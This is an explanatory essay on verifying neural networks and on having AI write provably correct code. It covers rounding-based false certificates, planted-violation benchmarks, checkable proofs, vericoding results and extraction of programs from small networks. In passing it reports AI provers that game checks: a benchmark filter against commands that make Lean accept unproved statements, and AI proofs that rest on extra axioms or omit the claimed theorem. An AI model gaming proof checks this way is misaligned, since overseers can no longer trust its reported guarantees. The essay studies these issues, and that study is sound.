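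Murray first looked for false certificates on three ordinary image classifiers and found them only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At commonly used distances, such as 0.3, a search of the certified test images found none. Murray then added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and made the next layer subtract the effect. In real arithmetic the two changes almost exactly cancel, but 32-bit numbers near a million lie 0.0625 apart, so rounding removes much of the signal. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of those images, Murray found another image within distance 0.3 that the network labels differently. Similar changes to the other two classifiers produced 204 and 370 false certificates, or 2.5 and 7.9 percent of the approved images. The true counts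 could be higher, because the search may have missed some.

To fix this, Murray separately calculates how far rounding can move the outputs for any input within distance ε, and requires m to exceed Lε by at least that amount. The new method rejects every certificate that the search refuted, takes milliseconds per image, and loses little coverage on all but one model. Murray proved the theory with Rocq, a program for checking mathematical proofs, but the certifier is a separate, unverified Python program, and the method covers only simple, fully connected networks.

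### Planting violations for verifiers to miss

Software bugs need a test that doesn't depend on a rival tool finding the violation. Zhou and colleagues, who include developers of α,β-CROWN, built SoundnessBench by planting known violations. For each input box, they picked a point near the edge and trained a network to mislabel it while still resisting attacks everywhere else in the box. They kept the wrong label's margin small because a clear mistake would be easier for attack programs to find. To keep the network resistant to earlier attacks, they continued training it on the 300 most recent ones for each example.

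Zhou and colleagues then ran much stronger attacks and discarded every planted violation that these found. Of 260 planted violations in 26 small networks, 206 survived. The survivors were very hard to hit. In one network with a box extending 0.5 in each direction, the violations lay on average only 0.00026 from a correctly labeled point. The benchmark also included examples without planted violations, so that developers couldn't assume that "holds" was always wrong.

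The benchmark exposed bugs in three verifiers. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both "proved" false properties of two networks with average-pooling layers, which replace each small block of an image by its average. Both tools relied on the library auto_LiRPA, which treated the blocks as never overlapping. The blocks in these networks did overlap, so the library gave wrong bounds without warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Because the two tools shared the library, their agreement was poor evidence that either was right.

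The 2023 version of Marabou failed on a third type of network and on transformers, where it reported 19 of 20 false properties as proved. Its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi, a commercial optimization program, but have not found the cause. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no errors, though neither could process the transformers. Verifiers also failed to prove many of the instances that had no planted violations, so some of the good results reflect caution or timeouts.

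VNN-COMP has adopted versions of the benchmark. The 2026 version has 60 instances, of which 14 appear to be true. α,β-CROWN proved those 14, found valid violations in 45 others, and got the last one wrong, which was its only error in the regular track. NeuralSAT made eight errors. Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, uses logic puzzles with known answers, encoded as networks much as in the proof of NP-completeness. Four tools solved all 100, while CORA made one error and SuperSimple made 14. Such tests can reveal bugs in a verifier but cannot prove that it has none.

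### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier could instead output a proof for a separate program to check. The checker can be far simpler than the verifier, so Cordeiro and colleagues suggest verifying only the checker. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), the proof is a tree that follows the verifier's case splits, with a list of coefficients for each case at the end of a branch. By Farkas' lemma, any set of linear inequalities with no solution can be combined into a contradiction, and the coefficients specify how to combine them.

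For the two-neuron function from earlier, let y₁ = ReLU(x) and y₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5). The property is y₁ − y₂ ≤ 0.5, so the proof assumes y₁ − y₂ > 0.5 and derives a contradiction in both cases:

- If x ≤ 0, then y₁ = 0. Adding −y₂ ≤ 0 gives y₁ − y₂ ≤ 0.
- If x ≥ 0, then y₁ = x. Adding x − 0.5 − y₂ ≤ 0 gives y₁ − y₂ ≤ 0.5.

All the coefficients here are 1. The checker has to confirm that the two cases cover every x, that each inequality follows from the network, and that the sums are right. It doesn't have to search for coefficients or decide where to split. It also needs no division, which makes its arithmetic more reliable. If the verifier answered "holds" because of its own rounding error, the check fails at one of the cases and the user gets a warning.

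Marabou can produce such proofs and includes its original checker for them. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) presents another checker, written in Imandra, a programming language that also lets users prove theorems about their programs. Duong and Nguyen, who develop NeuralSAT, have worked with Dwyer on APTP, a system for generating and checking proofs.

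The main drawback of verifiers that produce proofs is the size of those proofs. These verifiers usually record many intermediate results in case the proof depends on them later. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the resulting proofs as extremely large and presents algorithms for removing unnecessary parts. The best one shortened proofs by 37 to 82 percent on average and cut checking time by 30 to 88 percent. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) adds that a verifier may have to switch off some of its optimizations to produce proofs, which slows the search. It proposes shorter proofs about a simplified version of the network, but describes this as work in progress.

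In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, β-CROWN averaged 208,018 cases per query. If each case needed 1,000 coefficients of eight bytes, the proof for an average query would take up roughly 1.7 gigabytes. A checker could still read it one case at a time.

Checked proofs would guard against bugs in the verifier, but not against differences between real and rounded arithmetic. A valid proof about the real-number network would not detect Szász's switches. To rule them out, the proof would have to cover the arithmetic the deployed network uses.

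The organizers of both the 2025 and 2026 competitions describe requiring proofs for "holds" answers as a longer-term goal. Tegmark and Omohundro want trust to rest on a checker of a few hundred lines, which most network verifiers don't currently offer. Users of α,β-CROWN must trust the tool itself, the GPU software beneath it and, for some benchmarks, Gurobi.

Defenders of direct verification can reply that better engineering could close this gap. Marabou already produces checkable proofs, and the fastest tools compute much of what such a proof needs. For every case it settles, β-CROWN has found slopes and weights that give a sufficient bound. If it saved these, along with the ones used to bound each neuron, a small program could recalculate the bounds in exact arithmetic without repeating the search.

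## Why would a program be easier to verify than a network?

Engineers could make network verifiers produce checkable proofs, so the case for code needs more than a small, trustworthy checker. Tegmark and Omohundro give further reasons in different parts of their paper, and their argument rests on five premises:

1. Learning needs a neural network, but running what the network has learned does not.
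2. A program divides into parts that can be proved separately.
3. An AI can write a program and its proof together, so people need to keep only the programs that come with a proof.
4. Finding a proof is hard, but checking one is easy.
5. AI is quickly getting better at finding proofs.

Easy checking and better provers would also help with proofs about networks, so any advantage of code has to come mainly from the first three premises.

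### The two-neuron function as a program

To prove that f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) never exceeds 0.5, a network verifier needed straight-line bounds and a split into two cases. The same function can be written as

f(x) = min(max(x, 0), 0.5).

Both versions give 0 when x is negative, x when x is between 0 and 0.5, and 0.5 when x is larger. Proving that the new version never exceeds 0.5 takes one step, because its output is the smaller of two numbers, one of which is 0.5. This proof holds for every real x, whereas the verifier covered only the range from −1 to 1.

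The new version also avoids rounding errors, because min and max return one of their inputs unchanged, whereas rounding can change the network's output. Between 2^23 and 2^24, the 32-bit format can represent only whole numbers. For x = 8,388,609, the exact value of x − 0.5 lies halfway between two of them, and the usual rule rounds it down to 8,388,608. The network then outputs 1, twice the supposed maximum.

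The expression min(max(h(x), 0), 0.5) is at most 0.5 for any function h that returns a number, even if h is a language model with a trillion weights. A programmer who knows which limit matters can put it in the last line of a program, and nothing earlier in the program can break it. The filter that rejects a chess network's illegal moves works the same way.

However, the example was easy for reasons that may not apply to learned knowledge. Someone had already noticed that the two neurons limit x to a range. Showing that the two versions agree requires checking three cases, about as much work as the original proof, so rewriting the function mostly moved the work from verification to translation.

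The weights were also unusually tidy. Training might instead produce 1.001 × ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), which equals 0.501 at x = 1. Rewriting that as min(max(x, 0), 0.5), which equals 0.5 at the same point, would change the function. An exact program would return 0 below zero, 1.001x up to 0.5, and 0.001x + 0.5 beyond that. This program lists the network's cases, and for a network with n unstable neurons the list could have up to 2^n entries.

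Finally, the requirement was a limit written explicitly in the program. No line of code can express "answers 'cat' only when the picture shows a cat" in the same way. The bound holds for every h because it doesn't depend on what h computes, so it cannot show that h gives good answers.

### Learning and running

Networks learn well because their error changes smoothly with their weights. The derivative of the error with respect to a weight shows whether raising that weight slightly would reduce or increase the error, and by how much. A single backward pass computes the derivatives for all the weights, so training can improve them together in small steps. Programs have no such derivatives to guide a search, and changing one character of a Python program usually breaks it. The number of possible programs also grows exponentially with their length.

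After training, a network's weights are fixed and its gradients are no longer needed. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that ordinary software could replicate the network's functions without running more slowly. They add that the software might even be more efficient, since classical methods beat networks at basic tasks such as estimating a function of a few variables between known points (interpolation).

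Writing out a network's sums in C gives an equivalent program, but that program is as hard to verify as the network. Verification requires an equivalent program whose structure helps with a proof, and the success of gradient-based training is no evidence that one exists. Finding such a program for interpolation is only weak evidence that one exists for translation or conversation, because mathematicians had good methods for interpolation long before neural networks and nothing comparable for the other two.

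Language models also keep learning, in a sense, while they run. A chatbot can read the rules of a newly invented game in its prompt and then play the game, although its weights stay the same. A program that replaced the chatbot would need this ability too, so it would have to contain a method of learning as well as the results of past learning.

### Dividing a proof into parts

Tegmark and Omohundro support the second premise with a calculation. Suppose finding a proof of length n means searching 2^n candidates. A proof twice as long requires searching 2^(2n). If it splits into two halves, however, a prover can search for each half separately and try only 2^n + 2^n. For n = 20, that is about two million candidates instead of a trillion. They expect proofs about programs to split this way because programmers already divide their work into small functions and have an informal argument for why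 each is correct.

Verifying a program in halves takes less work only if we know what to prove where the halves meet. In software, a *contract* specifies this by stating what a function requires of its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. For example, a search function may require a sorted list, which a sorting function guarantees. The proof about the search uses only this guarantee, so a programmer who installs a faster sorting function has to prove only the new function correct.

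Loops have something similar, called an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and after every round. Suppose a program copies n bytes, using a counter i that starts at 0 and stops at n. The invariant is 0 ≤ i ≤ n. Inside the loop i is less than n, so the program reads a byte that exists, and adding 1 to i still leaves it at most n. This short argument works for any n, just as the proof about the binary adder covered numbers of any length.

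Networks also have parts, and the limits that bound propagation computes for each layer act as contracts between them. But these contracts are loose because they record little about how neurons vary together. A tighter contract would have to describe the joint behavior of perhaps thousands of numbers, and training doesn't produce one. Each layer also usually has its own weights, so a proof about one layer can't simply be repeated for the next. Tegmark and Omohundro cite research suggesting that language models can sometimes be decomposed into modules. If so, the modules could make both direct verification and distillation easier.

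Dividing ordinary software into modules doesn't automatically divide the proof either. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 43 multi-module software projects with a total of 2,705 specifications, such as the requirement that a newly created account in a ledger has a balance of zero. The best agent wrote the code and proved every specification for 27 projects, but it proved none for the hardest ones. The unsolved projects mostly had requirements that involve several modules at once, such as the consistency of a protocol. Agents tackled these requirements one at a time instead of building a library of shared intermediate results, though better agents may learn to build one.

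### Rice's theorem and the freedom to choose

One objection is that a network is itself a comparatively simple program, and general programs are much harder to verify in theory. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless the property holds for all programs or for none.

The proof for one property conveys the idea. Suppose an algorithm D could determine whether any given program ever outputs a number above 0.5. For any program P that outputs nothing itself, we can write a new program that runs P and then outputs 1. The new program outputs a number above 0.5 exactly when P finishes, so D could also determine whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program, so D cannot exist.

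For a fixed ReLU network on a box of inputs, by contrast, a complete verifier always reaches an answer if it has enough time and exact arithmetic. This advantage is smaller for a deployed language model, which runs repeatedly on its own output. With unlimited external memory, such a system can in principle carry out any computation, so Rice's theorem applies to it too.

The third premise resolves the objection because developers don't need a method that works for every program if an AI can write a program and its proof together. They can discard any program that comes without a proof, even if many of the discarded programs are correct. Similarly, mathematicians prove theorems even though no algorithm can decide every statement of arithmetic.

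Developers can also choose networks that are easy to verify, as in certified training, but these networks are often much less accurate. The third premise therefore favors code only if requiring a proof reduces performance less for programs than for networks. Whether it does probably depends on the task.

Ye and colleagues found that the freedom to choose the code both helped and hindered verification. On easier projects, agents avoided algorithms that were hard to verify by writing simpler ones that met the same specifications. Simpler algorithms can have drawbacks that the specification doesn't cover. For example, insertion sort is easy to prove correct, but it needs about 250 billion comparisons to sort a million items in random order, while merge sort needs about 20 million. On harder projects, agents rewrote one part of the code and broke proofs or caused build errors elsewhere. *P³*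 (2026) describes a method meant to avoid this by having the agent plan the program and the proof together, instead of finishing the program first.

### How well AI writes proved programs

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reports the success rates of 27 to 82 percent that Tegmark, one of the coauthors, cites. The team collected 12,504 specifications and used the 10,868 that passed its quality checks. A language model receives a specification with gaps for the code and proof. It fills them in, a verification tool checks the result, and any error messages go back to the model for another attempt, usually up to five attempts in all. A filter rejects known tricks, such as a command that makes the language Lean accept a statement without proof.

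Models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus (a tool for verifying Rust programs) and 27 percent in Lean. Dafny and Verus use an automatic solver for much of the proof, while Lean proofs generally need more detailed guidance from their author. The mix of tasks also differed between languages. *AlgoVeri* makes the comparison fairer by setting the same requirements for 77 classical algorithms in all three. Gemini-3 Flash, a Google model, solved 40.3 percent of these in Dafny.

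Most of the tasks in the original benchmark require a single function. One of these, the binary adder, belongs to a group of 62 tasks on arithmetic with large numbers. Nine models together solved only eight of the 62 (12.9 percent) in Lean, although the mathematics is mostly elementary.

*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) repeated 423 of the Lean tasks in spring 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 24.6 percent, compared with 22.5 percent for GPT-5 in the original tests. But the models had no tools and had to answer without reasoning first, and the paper warns that the result doesn't reflect what current models can do.

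Agents do far better. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Opus 5 at a high effort setting, solved all 100 of its proof tasks, which came from existing software-verification projects in Lean. These tasks are easier than vericoding in one respect, because the program is supplied and only the proof is missing, but they come from real projects instead of textbook exercises. The 27 percent figure for Lean therefore probably understates what today's models can do by a wide margin.

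Success rates also depend on how much the specifications demand. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of specifications and found a handful that a trivial program could satisfy. The blog kirancodes.me describes a similar case, a theorem about a data-compression program written in Lean. The theorem states that compressing any data of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns the original. A program that left the data unchanged in both steps would satisfy this theorem, so a user who wants smaller files needs a further requirement.

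### What provers have established about real software

Software verifiers have a yearly competition, SV-COMP, which is much larger than VNN-COMP. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports that the 2026 edition evaluated 61 verifiers on 36,402 C tasks and 11 verifiers on 1,731 Java tasks. The C programs include small exercises with loops and arrays, Linux device drivers, and the standard command-line tools of Unix-like systems. Another 836 tasks concern an Intel module for isolating virtual machines, up from 146 a year earlier.

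Each C task asks about one of six properties:

- The program never calls a certain function.
- It accesses and frees memory correctly and never loses track of memory it has reserved.
- It frees all reserved memory before it ends.
- Its calculations with signed whole numbers never overflow.
- Parallel parts of the program never interfere through unsynchronized access to the same data.
- It always finishes.

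Testers can use the first property to check more specific requirements by making the program call the forbidden function whenever one is violated. The other five properties make sense for almost any program. Local robustness is a similarly general requirement for image classifiers, but a robustness proof covers only images close to one picture, whereas a proof of memory safety covers every input the program accepts.

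SV-COMP also has a better way of catching wrong answers. Every task comes with an expected result, so the organizers can penalize a false "holds" even if no rival tool finds a violation. Tools produce *witnesses*, which give evidence for their answers, and separate programs checked 229,118 of these in 2026. However, the competition has no witness format for proofs that a C program is memory-safe. Beyer and Strejček complain that C and Java lack a clear formal definition, which makes it harder to say exactly what a proof about a C program covers. Network verifiers have a comparable problem with rounding.

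Other projects prove more than generic properties. The seL4 kernel, which Tegmark and Omohundro use as their example of enormous effort, has a proof linking its C code to an abstract specification. *PROMISE* (2026) calls this the first machine-checked proof of functional correctness for a complete general-purpose kernel. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof took 20 person-years to cover 8,700 lines of C. That is about two lines of C per person per working day, with 23 lines of proof for each.

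AI agents have since written much longer proofs.

| Software | What the proof establishes | Length of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | The C code does what an abstract specification says | 200,000 lines |
| xv6 kernel | The file system stays consistent, even after crashes | About 1.27 million lines by AI agents |
| 123 open-source libraries | 239 test programs run without crashing | About 180 million lines |

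*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) proves that xv6, a small kernel written for teaching, runs arbitrary user code safely within the memory it assigns to that code. The proof is about 41,000 lines long and extends down to a model of the processor. Like the limit of 0.5 on h(x), this guarantee doesn't depend on what the user's program does. That program could in principle be a neural network, so verified code can help contain a network without replacing it.

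The largest project is a collaboration between Anthropic and the verification company Theorem. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains that verification used to be impractical for most software because it required years of expert work. The project's libraries already had *fuzz tests*, which run a program on many semi-random inputs to look for crashes. The researchers turned these tests into specifications, and Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs within a few weeks.

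EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the specifications require each test program to exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, whereas a typical query about vision transformers covers only 10^1466 pictures. The larger number doesn't necessarily make the libraries harder to verify, because programs that process input in loops can be verified with invariants, which make the number of inputs almost irrelevant.

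The guarantees apply only to the tested entry points, and they assume a single-threaded program and a simplified model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. Claude patched some libraries before proving them safe, and it could not prove others safe. EconoTimes notes that the libraries may still contain other bugs.

Verifying the compiled program narrows the gap between what a proof covers and what actually runs, so users need not trust the compiler. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar proof for a Linux program on x86, a processor family that is harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used.

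Anthropic's project also produced proofs about what programs compute. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression program zlib follows the published standard. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and a proof that the interpreter follows a formal description of Python's behavior. The interpreter matched the standard one on 99.95 percent of more than 1.7 million random programs, and the differences were known edge cases.

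None of this software replaces a language model or an image classifier. People already knew how to write kernels, compression programs and interpreters, and they had reasons for each part of the design that a prover could turn into contracts and invariants. The results support the claim that AI can prove properties of conventional programs, but they don't show that knowledge now found only in networks can be written as programs of this kind.

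### Cheap checks and fast provers

The premise about checking has held up well. In *Prediction* (2025), Kleppmann argues that writing proofs is an ideal job for language models because the checker rejects invalid proofs, so mistakes do no harm and the model tries again. In November 2026, an Anthropic model proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), six checkers accepted the proof although nobody had read it. Tegmark and Omohundro had this situation in mind.

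However, a checker can establish only that a proof is valid, not that it proves the intended statement. In October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical papers written by AI. Novaknown reports that about 38 of the 290 proof files that came with them didn't state the theorem claimed in the paper. Proofs can also rest on extra axioms. In one set of 100 software proofs by an AI agent, all passed the benchmark's ordinary rules, but only 89 passed stricter rules that disallowed certain axioms. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude from their work at a verification company that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models because proofs have become easier to produce.

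The forecast about speed has also come true. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro pointed to a system that could prove 82.6 percent of the theorems in a Metamath collection, up from 56.5 percent two years before that system appeared. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented a complete proof of the theorem. Claude wrote the proof in 11 days, and it contains 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

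The same progress in AI could also speed up network verification. AI has already written most of Vibecheck, a leading verifier, and a strong prover might find shortcuts that branch and bound misses. But if the only proof of a network's property is a list of 2^60 cases, better AI cannot shorten it. A short proof usually reflects some reason why the statement is true, such as a loop's invariant. A good programmer has such a reason before writing the loop, while training reduces a network's error whether or not anyone could explain how the network works.

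### Can a program hold what a large model knows?

The most serious objection to code is that a program containing all the knowledge in a large model might be as large and tangled as the model's weights. But a large program can still be simple enough to verify. A dictionary program may have ten million entries, yet a short proof can show that it always returns the entry stored under a given word, whatever the entries are. That proof does not show that the entries are correct, which would require a specification of every word's meaning.

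Size alone may not make verification impossible. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte at one byte per weight. Suppose, for illustration, that its knowledge would fit into a program one hundredth that size. At 40 characters per line, the program would have 250 million lines. With as much proof per line as seL4, it would need almost six billion lines of proof, about 32 times as many as Claude wrote in a few weeks for the 123 libraries. AI companies could conceivably produce that much.

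Tangled knowledge is harder to verify, even when it is written as a program. Recognizing a friend's face, for example, may depend on thousands of weak clues. A program could give each clue a weight, add them up and compare the total with a threshold, but then it would be a neural network written in another notation. Contracts and invariants help only if the knowledge has parts that someone can describe separately.

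One reply is Tegmark's conjecture that more intelligent minds can export a larger share of their knowledge as code. If it is right, systems close to superintelligence could export a great deal. But he compares only two species, cats and people, which is too few to establish a trend, and cats differ from people in ways other than intelligence, such as having no language.

Recent AI results give the conjecture some further support. Claude's Python interpreter turned knowledge of a programming language into verified code, and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem did something similar for mathematics. But in both fields, people had already written down most of the relevant knowledge precisely. Higher success rates in vericoding are indirect evidence at best, because they measure how well a model meets someone else's specification, not how much of its own knowledge it can turn into code.

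The share of a model's knowledge that can be exported to code could also grow while the amount left in the network grows. If one model can export 20 percent of 100 units of knowledge, 80 units stay in the network. If its successor can export half of 1,000 units, 500 stay. People who insisted on deploying only code would give up more ability with the second model than with the first, and would have a stronger incentive to deploy the network anyway.

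Researchers could test the conjecture by asking a series of increasingly capable models to write ordinary programs for tasks that the models do well, such as judging whether a review is favorable. The programs would not be allowed to contain or call a neural network. If Tegmark is right, the accuracy of the programs should get steadily closer to that of the models that wrote them. The test would need tasks for which good programs don't already exist, because otherwise a model could succeed by recalling a program from its training data.

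## What has been extracted from networks and then verified?

Researchers have turned small neural networks into ordinary programs and, in some cases, proved that the program meets a requirement. Nobody has yet turned a large language model, which is much larger, into an ordinary program. Several of the experiments date from 2018 and 2019, before Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal. They come from reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation.

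### Decision trees that play Pong

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method for training a decision tree to imitate a network. Each internal node of the tree compares one input with a fixed number to choose a branch, and each leaf gives an action. The inputs that lead to a given leaf form a box, so a prover can treat the tree as a list of boxes, each with one action, without the approximations that a ReLU requires.

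The obvious way to train such a tree is to record the network's games and fit the tree to them. But a tree that makes a small mistake soon reaches situations that never came up in the network's games, so it has no examples to go by. VIPER avoids this with a loop:

1. Let the current tree play and record the situations it reaches. (In the first round, the network plays instead.)
2. Look up what the network would do in each situation.
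3. Add these examples to all the earlier ones and train a new tree.

VIPER then keeps the tree that performed best. It also gives more weight to situations in which a wrong move would lose more reward, such as the moment just before the ball reaches the paddle in Pong. The weight is the gap between the network's estimates of future reward for its chosen action and for the worst one. This weighting made the trees much smaller. A tree needed 769 nodes for a perfect score on Atari Pong, compared with 7,967 for a similar method without the weighting.

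The 769-node tree was extracted from a deep Q-network, whose standard version has about 1.7 million weights and takes images of the screen as input. The tree's input was seven numbers describing the ball and paddle, which other software had extracted from the images, so the tree replaced the network's choice of moves but not its image processing.

For this tree, Bastani and colleagues computed local robustness, which is how far the seven numbers could change before the tree chose a different action. This only requires finding the nearest box with a different action, and it took less than 2.9 seconds for each of five situations. They also ran Reluplex on a separate network that used the same seven numbers. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the situations and timed out after an hour on the fifth. Network verifiers have become much faster since then, so the gap would probably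 be smaller today.

They proved a stronger property, that the player never misses the ball, for a 31-node tree playing a toy version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. To cover an endless game, they only had to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen is always back there within 40 steps. The ball moves in straight lines and each leaf gives a fixed action, so the claim is a combination of linear inequalities, which an SMT solver can check.

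The solver first found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it, although the original network handled this case correctly. Bastani and colleagues found the part of the tree responsible and added a node at the top that chooses a safer action there. The solver then proved, in under five seconds, that the repaired tree never loses. The tree was readable enough for a person to repair by hand, whereas repairing a network usually means retraining it.

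The results for cart-pole were weaker. A tree with one comparison and two leaves was enough to balance the pole. The solver proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up, but only for the first ten time steps and with a linear approximation of the physics. The paper also proves that a cart-pole tree is stable, meaning that the system settles at its goal. Neither the network nor the tree extracted from it was stable, so this tree imitated a conventional controller instead, and the stability proof isn't an example of distillation.

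Trees can also become large. For a simulated running robot, VIPER produced a tree with 9,757 nodes that earned slightly less reward than the network, and Bastani and colleagues did not prove any properties of it. *MoËT* (2019) later used mixtures of trees, and *MAVIPER* (2022) extended VIPER to several agents acting at once.

### Programs that keep a machine safe

A program can calculate with its inputs instead of only comparing them with fixed numbers. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for car-racing programs that behave like a neural network trained to drive. A person supplies a *sketch*, which sets the general form of the program and leaves the numbers and conditions open. One resulting program controls the accelerator using only two of the 29 available sensors. It sets one target engine speed when the car is almost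 exactly in the middle of the track and a slightly lower one otherwise. The programs could complete a lap but did not drive as well as the network. Verma and colleagues report that standard tools could verify several properties of such programs.

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, made the proof part of the search. One of their programs keeps a pendulum upright with the single formula

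a = −12.05η − 5.87ω,

where a is the control action, η is the pendulum's angle and ω is the speed at which the angle changes. If the pendulum leans to the right and is still falling that way, the formula pushes it to the left.

To prove that a program stays safe indefinitely, Zhu and colleagues' method looks for a certificate like those in the cersyve benchmark, except that it is a polynomial E instead of a network. E must be positive in every unsafe state and zero or negative in every starting state, and it must never increase from one step to the next. A solver searches for E among polynomials of limited size. If the solver fails, the method narrows the range of starting states and tries again. Once the solver succeeds, the method picks a starting state that no proof covers yet and looks for another formula. The resulting program is a series of "if" statements, each with its own formula.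 When Zhu and colleagues tightened the pendulum's limit from 90 degrees to 23, the program needed three branches.

The method produced verified programs for all 15 control problems tested, which had between 2 and 18 variables. Each took between 41 seconds and about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. The largest networks, which controlled lines of cars driving close together, had hidden layers of 500, 400 and 300 neurons, or about 330,000 weights. The size of the network doesn't affect the proof, because the method uses only the actions the network takes.

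These experiments support the premise that training a controller may require a network even if the finished controller can run without one. In a version of the pendulum problem that limited the controller's force, training a linear formula directly failed despite many attempts, but imitating a trained network quickly produced one that worked. However, all 15 programs took longer than the networks to bring the machine to a steady state. In one driving problem, the program took 514 steps and the network took 146. The programs could use only linear formulas, so a richer sketch might have narrowed the gap.

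Zhu and colleagues therefore left the network in control and used the program as a *shield* rather than as a replacement. The shield predicts the state that the network's action would lead to and allows the action if E is zero or negative there. Otherwise, it substitutes the program's action. In 1,000 simulated runs with the pendulum, the network failed 60 times on its own. With the shield, the network never failed, and the shield intervened only 65 times.

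### From a recurrent network to Python

The methods above learn from a network's behavior without examining its weights. MIPS, short for mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis, is closer to what Tegmark and Omohundro proposed because it works from the network's internals. In *Opening the AI black box* (2024), Michaud, Liao and colleagues, including Tegmark, tested it on 62 simple tasks with lists of numbers or bits. MIPS produced a Python program with perfect accuracy for 32 of them.

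It begins by training a *recurrent network*, which reads a list one position at a time and stores what it needs to remember in a few numbers called the hidden state. At position i, the network combines the input xᵢ with the previous hidden state and then computes an output:

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ), yᵢ = g(hᵢ).

MIPS searches for the smallest network that makes no errors on a large batch of test examples. For binary addition, the input at each position is one digit from each of the two numbers being added, and the smallest network has two hidden values and about 30 weights.

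The next step simplifies the weights. Training mixes the hidden numbers in arbitrary ways, and the later weights undo the mixing. MIPS looks for a change of coordinates that leaves the network's outputs the same but sets as many weights as possible to simple values. It then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. This can make the final program much simpler. For adding the last five numbers in a list, one version of the program has unexplained constants such as 198 and 483, while the simplified version stores the last five inputs and adds them.

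MIPS then has to replace the continuous hidden state with bits or whole numbers. In the addition network, 10,000 recorded hidden states form four tight clusters, which correspond to the four combinations of two bits. MIPS tries all 24 ways of labeling the clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. For whole numbers, it looks for values separated by multiples of a common step. If a hidden number takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the values can be written as 1.5k + 0.2, with k equal to 1, 2, 4 and 5.

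At this point, f and g are simple lookup tables, and MIPS searches for the shortest formula that reproduces each one. For addition, the two bits are the output digit and the carry, and the formulas match the schoolbook method. The training examples contained only inputs and sums, so the network learned to compute the carry without being shown it.

The other successes were mostly even simpler. Nineteen of the 32 solved tasks need only addition, subtraction and a memory of earlier inputs. MIPS solved none of the five tasks whose smallest network had more than seven hidden numbers, and it also failed on some smaller ones. It failed on addition in base 3, although the network was almost as small as the one for binary addition. It could extract a running total modulo 3 but not modulo 4 through 8.

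Most of the failures Michaud and colleagues describe happened because the hidden state did not divide cleanly into discrete values. Sometimes noise put a few wrong entries in the lookup table, so no simple formula matched it exactly. In other tasks, such as finding the most frequent digit so far, the network stored information in a continuous quantity with no natural division into steps. They add that many attempts failed only narrowly, so better methods might solve more tasks. They also left out tasks the networks could not learn perfectly, so the 32 successes measure how well extraction works after training has succeeded.

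### What the addition proof covers

The paper gives a formal proof for only one of the 32 programs, binary addition, which was the example in Tegmark's 2023 talk. MIPS generated the Python program automatically, but the researchers translated it into Dafny and added the annotations that the verification tool needed. The Dafny version is 113 lines long, compared with about a dozen for the Python program. Michaud and colleagues list automating this work as a future goal.

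In the talk, Tegmark said the proof covers "any numbers whatsoever", but the published version requires both inputs to have exactly ten binary digits. The result also has ten digits, so the program drops the final carry and returns 0 for 1,023 + 1. The specification gives the same result because it uses Dafny's own ten-digit addition.

Two ten-digit binary inputs allow 2^20 combinations, or about a million. An ordinary computer could test them all in seconds, so the proof provides no more assurance than a complete test would. The extracted algorithm isn't limited to ten digits, because the same digit step works for numbers of any length, and a more general proof could use the argument in which the carries cancel. The experiment did show that a program recovered from weights can be simple enough for standard verification tools, at least when the network has about 30 weights and the algorithm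 is already well known.

### Extracting programs from transformers

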